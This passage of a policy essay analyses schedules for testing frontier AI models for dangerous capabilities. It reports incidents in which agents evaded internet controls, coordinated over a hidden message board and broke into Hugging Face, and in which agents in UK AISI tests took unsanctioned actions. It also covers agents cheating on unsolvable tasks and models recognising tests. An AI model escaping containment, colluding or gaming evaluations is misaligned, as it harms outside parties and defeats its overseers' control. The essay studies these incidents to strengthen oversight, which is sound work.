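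A third option is METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated it with more uncertainty about the human times. The doubling rate changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that is almost five months of progress. A rule to test when the horizon reaches eight hours could therefore trigger months early or late, while a rule to test when the horizon has doubled since the last assessment is much less affected.

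Even doublings of the time horizon aren't all equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's revised horizons also made better predictions in cross-validation, which tests a method on results held back from the fit, but this covered only software tasks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses Anthropic's index to forecast the horizons of new models, but that still predicts one general measure from another. No comparable test seems to have been published for forecasts of dangerous capabilities, and until one is, labs can't put error bars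 on those forecasts.

The industry-wide trend can also mislead a single lab. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed that year, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR, after an investigation inside Anthropic, estimated the recent speed-up there at about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. If it is right, a lab that tested every 13 weeks at the old speed would need to test every 6.5 weeks to allow the same progress between tests, or every 4.3 weeks at the top of the range.

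These measurements can also give conflicting results. In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models departed from its trend, while two capability indices stayed on theirs. METR researchers hypothesize that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use a longer output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A lab can schedule a full assessment without knowing the cause, by starting it when any one of the measurements reaches its trigger.

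### The jump in Claude Mythos Preview

The hardest recent test for such triggers came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and called it a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked this claim by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. These figures mostly reflect the models' ability to write attack code for known flaws.

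A lab that had scheduled its next cyber assessment for the date when the trend line reached a threshold could have been seven months late. At $5 million a week, that is a loss of about $150 million, or $65 million to $280 million across Epoch AI's range. This out-of-sample error matters most for a schedule, and it comes from extending a trend in the dangerous skill itself, which should be easier than predicting hacking ability from general ability.

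Testing an earlier version would not have revealed the full jump either. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored very close to GPT-5.5 on cyber benchmarks, while the April version scored far higher. The gap between the two checkpoints is equivalent to roughly four months of ordinary progress. Some commentators had dismissed Anthropic's claim based on results that turned out to come from the early checkpoint.

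The choice of test mattered just as much. Mythos Preview came close to the maximum score on Cybench and CyberGym, two of the first benchmarks used to compare it with GPT-5.5, so a cumulative sum of those scores would have shown little. The gap between the two models appeared on newer tests such as ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for 16 steps towards full control of a program. Partial credit is useful in a screening test because scores can start to rise before the model completes its first attack. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes models nearing the maximum score on tests across the field, so a lab has to keep replacing its cheap tests.

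Labs had no unsaturated benchmark for *finding* flaws that they could use as a screen. Epoch AI instead looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of credits for such work, so the rise may be due to more searching as well as a better model. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

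Some cheap measurements changed early enough to prompt a full assessment. Anthropic's general index gained 9 points between February and April 2026, about three times what its earlier trend predicted. A 4-point trigger would have prompted a new assessment well before the full gain, though it would not have singled out hacking. A compute trigger might also have worked. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Claude Mythos did not break the trend after accounting for its greater size and the time since earlier models, although the renewed ability to build larger models was itself a kind of break. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute called the model a step up at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly.

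In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that its newest model had not crossed the higher biological threshold, but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance. The Mythos Preview case mostly supports that doubt, because nothing in the cyber trend predicted the size of the jump. A schedule can still find a jump soon after it happens, if the lab has a test that the model hasn't saturated and runs it on recent checkpoints. The schedules below aim for this more modest goal.

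### Four schedules for the example lab

Here are four ways the example lab could schedule tests of its 26 weekly checkpoints, if a screen costs $5,000 and a full assessment costs $200,000. As before, each test detects 90% of crossings, and the screen has a 10% false alarm rate.

**One assessment at the end** of the run costs $0.2 million. The model is equally likely to cross the capability threshold at any time in the run, so the crossings that the assessment detects go unnoticed for 13 weeks on average. The assessment misses one in ten crossings.

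**A full assessment every week** costs 26 × $200,000 = $5.2 million. The mean delay is 1/0.9 − 1/2 = 0.6 weeks, by the delay formula from the discussion of testing frequency.

**A full assessment every two weeks.** Both figures change by a factor of two, to $2.6 million and 1.2 weeks.

Suppose the lab screens a checkpoint each week and runs a full assessment after each alarm and every 13 weeks. Over 26 weeks, the two scheduled assessments cost $400,000, and screening the other 24 checkpoints costs $120,000. If no checkpoint has crossed the capability threshold, 2.4 of the screenings cause false alarms on average, and the full assessments that follow cost another $480,000. The total is $1.0 million.

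The delay in the last schedule depends on why the screen misses crossings. If misses are independent from week to week, the two tests together find a crossing in any given week with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the mean delay is 1/0.81 − 1/2 = 0.7 weeks. Suppose instead that the screen always flags nine crossings out of ten and never flags the tenth, perhaps because the screen lacks a tool that the model needs. The mean delay for the nine is 0.6 weeks. Only the assessments run every 13 weeks can find the tenth, so its mean delay is 13 × (1/0.9 − 1/2) = 7.9 weeks. The overall mean is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 7.9 = 1.3 weeks.

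The last column of the table adds the expected loss from delay, at $5 million a week and an average of half a crossing per run.

| Schedule | Full assessments | Cost of testing | Mean delay | Testing plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at the end | 1 | $0.2 million | 13 weeks | $32.7 million |
| Every week | 26 | $5.2 million | 0.6 weeks | $6.7 million |
| Every two weeks | 13 | $2.6 million | 1.2 weeks | $5.7 million |
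| Screening, independent misses | 4.4 on average | $1.0 million | 0.7 weeks | $2.8 million |
| Screening, repeated misses | 4.4 on average | $1.0 million | 1.3 weeks | $4.4 million |

On these numbers, screening replaces about five-sixths of the weekly assessments and is the cheapest option even if the screen keeps missing the same crossings. It leaves $1.1 million of the lab's $2 million budget, enough to fully assess five or six of the fine-tunes.

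The 13-week interval between scheduled assessments is the weak part of the plan. These assessments are meant to catch crossings that the screen can't detect, so the lab should set the interval by applying the square-root rule to those crossings alone. If the screen can't detect one crossing in ten, the best interval is about six weeks. Running four scheduled assessments instead of two raises the cost of testing to $1.35 million but lowers the combined figure from $4.4 million to $3.7 million.

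These calculations leave out the time an assessment takes. If each takes two weeks, the mean delays become 15, 2.6 and 3.2 weeks for the first three schedules, and 2.7 or 3.3 weeks for screening. Weekly assessments would also keep two teams busy all the time, whereas one team could usually handle the screening plan. The lab can avoid most of the extra delay by tightening security as soon as the screen raises an alarm, as OpenAI did with Astra before its tests were complete. Crossings that the screen can detect would then go without stronger safeguards for only about 0.6 weeks, less than under any schedule that waits for full assessments. However, this would cause about five weeks of unnecessary restrictions per run, two for each false alarm.

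The table also assumes that the full assessment's misses are independent. If they share a cause, every schedule misses the same crossings. The table ignores the fine-tunes and assumes a crossing is equally easy to detect at any time.

The result depends most on the share of crossings that the screen never detects. With full assessments every 13 weeks, the screening plan has a longer mean delay than full assessments every two weeks once that share passes 8%, and a higher overall cost once it passes 17%. If the screen never detects a quarter of crossings, running a full assessment about every four weeks, with screening in between, brings the overall cost down to about $4.5 million, compared with $5.7 million for full assessments every two weeks.

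The lab could estimate the hidden share by trying its screen on known dangerous models. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 17%, it would need 16 separate past crossings, all of which the screen flagged. No lab is likely to have that many, so for now labs should choose the shorter interval.

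## What would a well-kept schedule still miss?

The example lab could follow the screening plan perfectly and still come to harm. The plan works only if the tests happen before the model can do damage, measure the right skill, and are safe to run, and if the lab wants to know the results. Two accidents during testing in the summer of 2026 showed how easily some of these conditions fail.

### Use before testing

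Most required tests fall due around release, but a company's staff start using a model well before that, and a model in reinforcement learning runs programs while it is still learning. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) lists three dangers that a release test does nothing to prevent: someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR asked companies at least to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also pointed out that training is harder to undo than use. Thieves can still take a model's weights after the company withdraws it from customers or staff.

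Eighteen months later, OpenAI had an accident of the third kind. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release trigger would not have required testing it. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it either.

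The trouble began during training. In the table, an agent is one copy of a model working on its own task.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first sign |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared system | 0 |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | 14 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the evaluation continue | 46 |
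| 8 July | After a repair, agents rebuild their message board and regain internet access | 57 |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 60 |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the runs | 68 |

In September, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is right, but that doesn't mean more frequent capability tests would have prevented the accident. The break-in happened during a capability evaluation, and OpenAI already had two warnings. The first came in late May, when one of its teams noticed the message board and the internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know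 how significant these were. The second was an alert in June. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the people who responded to it traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and still saw no need to stop. An extra test in June would probably have produced one more alert for the same people.

Monitoring and clear authority to stop a run would have helped more. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs by reading the models' written reasoning, but not these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI first used lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

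Monitoring costs less than testing. OpenAI estimates that it takes 20% of the computing used by the monitored model, so it would add about $10,000 to an assessment that uses $50,000 of computing. Staff also have to be available to answer alarms at any hour.

A monitor can't detect a skill that the model hasn't used, so the lab also needs a test before internal use. The lab could keep each new checkpoint from most staff until it passes a screen, which would delay access by a day or so. If the lab required a full assessment instead, staff would always work with a model at least two weeks old. For a company that uses its own models for research, that delay could easily cost more than the $200,000 assessment.

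### Negative results get old

A negative result shows only that the testers' methods didn't get the model to succeed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives an example from 2024. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

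More recent gains vary widely. OpenAI's changes to gpt-oss in 2025 took it past the experts on one biology test but barely improved its hacking. In 2026, a longer output limit added about 27 points on Pilditch's writing tasks. A tester therefore can't apply a standard correction for weak elicitation. No one seems to have published a systematic estimate of how much the newest models' scores on dangerous tasks rise with better elicitation methods.

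The Hugging Face incident suggests another way that tests can underestimate what models can do. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone, but they shared discoveries and pooled computing power from separate runs. OpenAI believes this took their abilities well beyond what any one agent could have achieved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, counted 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time would not measure what 700 can do together. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem that Apollo Research (2026) calls evaluation awareness.

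People keep finding better ways to use a model even if its weights never change. Suppose, as an invented example, that a released model tested 10 points below a threshold, and that new tools and methods add an average of half a point a month to the best score people can get from it. If the gain after *t* months has a standard deviation of √*t* points, the chance that the model is over the threshold is 0.2% after six months, 12% after a year and 41% after 18 months. A lab that wanted to keep this chance below 1% would have to test again after about seven months. A single improvement like the one for GPT-4 Turbo would use up the whole margin.

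The lab should therefore retest when methods improve, as well as on fixed dates. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute similarly suggested new tests after a company connects a model to new tools or lets customers fine-tune it, and after outsiders release something that could draw out new abilities, such as a new agent framework.

Each screen costs the example lab about $25,000, including follow-up on false alarms, so rescreening ten older models would cost about $250,000 each time. The lab can reduce this cost by trying a new method first on the one or two models closest to a threshold. If the method adds 3 points to their scores, models 20 points below the threshold can probably wait. A lab can't withdraw a model with public weights if a later screen is positive, so such a model needs a larger margin before release.

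### Dangers that nobody tests for

Evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of, so they would have no test for a biological threat that people have missed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* suggests that a language model also trained on genetic data might recognise such a threat.

The evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident had a similar gap. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, each of which requires an agent to break a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The most alarming thing the agents did was organise themselves and break into another company, which added nothing to their scores. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's technical report as calling this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Had the agents stayed within bounds, the benchmark would have measured their skill at software exploitation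 without showing OpenAI what they could do as a group.

Good tests also become much less useful once models can pass them. Kovacs (December 2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range (a simulated network on which people or models practise attacks) the UK AI Security Institute had built. A lab would learn very little from running the same range on every later checkpoint.

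When the right test doesn't exist, the lab can apply safeguards before anyone has shown a crossing. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed, *d* the weekly cost of an undetected crossing, *r* the share of that cost that a safeguard prevents, and *k* the safeguard's own weekly cost. The safeguard is worthwhile if

*p* > *k* / (*rd*).

In the running example, *d* is $5 million and crossings happen once a year on average. If the lab starts with a safe model and learns nothing from tests, the chance of a crossing within *t* weeks is 1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/52</sup>. The table shows when a safeguard that prevents nine-tenths of the harm becomes worth its cost.

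| Weekly cost of the safeguard | Chance of a crossing that justifies it | Time until the chance is that high |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2.2% | 1.2 weeks |
| $500,000 | 11% | 6 weeks |
| $2 million | 44% | 31 weeks |

The cheapest safeguards should be on for almost the whole run. The most expensive, such as stopping training, would not be worth the expense within 26 weeks unless there were some evidence of danger. The numbers are only a rough guide, because a lab has to guess how often a danger it hasn't imagined will appear. Broad safeguards suit such dangers better than narrow safeguards do. Isolating a model from the internet and restricting access to its weights can reduce many kinds of harm, while a filter for questions about pathogens helps with only one.

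After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, locked away the research model's weights, and moved staff to security and alignment. It gave no total, but reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Some of that came from adding safeguards in a hurry, and building the same isolation before the first run would probably have cost less.

### When testing does the damage

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an accident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with internet access and some safety filters off to find out the most they can do. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the institute's technical paper on what happened between 25 and 28 July. In 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, AISI found 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. These actions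 failed, and AISI knows of no harm from them.

These actions came from ten of the 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts don't show which model is more prone to them, since that also depends on how many runs each model had. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reports that AISI may have contributed by using permissive settings and by not telling the agents explicitly what they must not do online.

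About 8% of runs went wrong in this way. At that rate, 32 independent runs would have a 94% chance of at least one such episode, so testing more often raises the chance of an accident. The lab should include this risk in the cost of a test. If each test has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage, the expected damage adds $100,000 and brings the cost to $300,000. The square-root rule then lengthens the best interval from 2.0 weeks to 2.5.

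AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, about two months after the incident, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) that it could resume most of its testing. In the meantime, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold and had released it. A schedule that depends on one outside tester can therefore lose coverage when that coverage is most needed.

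Politics caused another gap. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A lab can depend less on any one tester by keeping a second team ready, but it must then pay for people and secure systems that it may seldom use.

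Before resuming testing, AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor tests in real time and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. Tighter controls make a test safer but can also make it less realistic, since AISI had allowed internet access because attackers have it. How much realism is lost depends on the skill being tested, since a browser helped gpt-oss with biology but hardly at all with hacking. A lab could run most tests offline and allow open internet access only in a few closely supervised runs.

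As models improve, evaluators need harder tasks to measure them, but an agent that can't solve a task honestly may look for a way to cheat. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's tasks, or 22% of the total. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task seems broken or impossible. Testers should watch how this affects scores, because a model that gives up easily may look weaker than it is.

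### Who benefits from not finding a crossing?

A company that discovers a crossing may have to delay a release, restrict its customers or pay for better security, but most of the harm from an undetected crossing would fall on other people. If the company, even in good faith, counts only a hundredth of that harm, its *d* falls from $5 million a week to $50,000, and the square-root rule gives an interval of about 20 weeks instead of two.

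The incentive is worse when finding a crossing would itself cost the company money. Suppose the discovery would delay a launch and cost $50 million in sales. At $50,000 a week, finding the crossing 13 weeks sooner would save the company only $650,000, so a purely selfish company would not look. Real companies care about more than this, since OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating and published its own failures in the Hugging Face incident. The incentive is more likely to influence small decisions, such as which checkpoint to test, how hard to try to draw out its abilities, and where to set a cut-off.

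It can also influence how much outsiders see. According to Forlini, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7–13 July. That week includes the breach, but not the first signs in May or the decision in June to let the evaluation continue.

*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (Apollo Research, 2026) makes a related argument about models that secretly work against their developers. Companies study their training runs mainly to fix capability and usability problems. A model that hides its aims well may cause no problem that would lead a hurried product team to investigate. The argument is weaker for skills that customers pay for, such as finding software flaws, because companies measure those anyway. It applies better to biological weapons, where there is no product to improve.

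The usual remedy is outside evaluators, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading companies promised to let them work inside their firms. More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how this should work. They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's senior risk staff, to control what they publish, and to be protected from retaliation. They also want a ban on any payment that depends on the findings.

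OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research (2026) says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine the company's controls during training, testing and internal use. METR will have access to checkpoints and monitoring records to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

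Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. OpenAI bases each group's access on what its assessment needs. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo may tell readers when such limits affect its conclusions, which should make it harder for OpenAI to use them to hide a bad result.

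The bigger limitation for a testing schedule is what the assessments cover. OpenAI says the first ones focus on alignment and safeguards. They could catch another Hugging Face incident, but their stated purpose does not include checking whether OpenAI has missed a model crossing a capability threshold. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

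Six people working for four months, at an assumed $25,000 per person per month, would cost $600,000, as much as three of the example lab's full assessments. One benefit is that outsiders bring different tools and prompts and are less likely to repeat the lab's own mistakes. Apollo, which has an interest in selling this work, also points out that evaluators can study checkpoints while training continues, so their work need not delay a release.

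The company also takes a security risk when it gives evaluators access. It can keep bulky material such as training data on its own machines, but it can't make an evaluator forget a valuable idea that fits in a sentence. *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, published by Compare the Cloud, describes a warning from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that state-sponsored hackers could exploit evaluators' access.

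The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessment particularly valuable for models near or past a capability threshold. That is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it means the timing of outside assessment depends on the company's own measurement of how close a model is to the threshold. A lab could avoid this by letting the outside assessors choose some checkpoints at random. If a dangerous trait appeared in eight of the 26 weekly checkpoints and then faded, four random picks would include at least one of the eight about 80% of the time. Screening those four would cost $20,000.

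Apollo suggests a version of this that developers could start immediately. The evaluator would send a fixed set of tests, and the developer would run them and return the full transcripts. The evaluator would still have to check the transcripts for refusals, missing tools and short time limits, because a developer that controls the setup can get a low score from a dangerous model.
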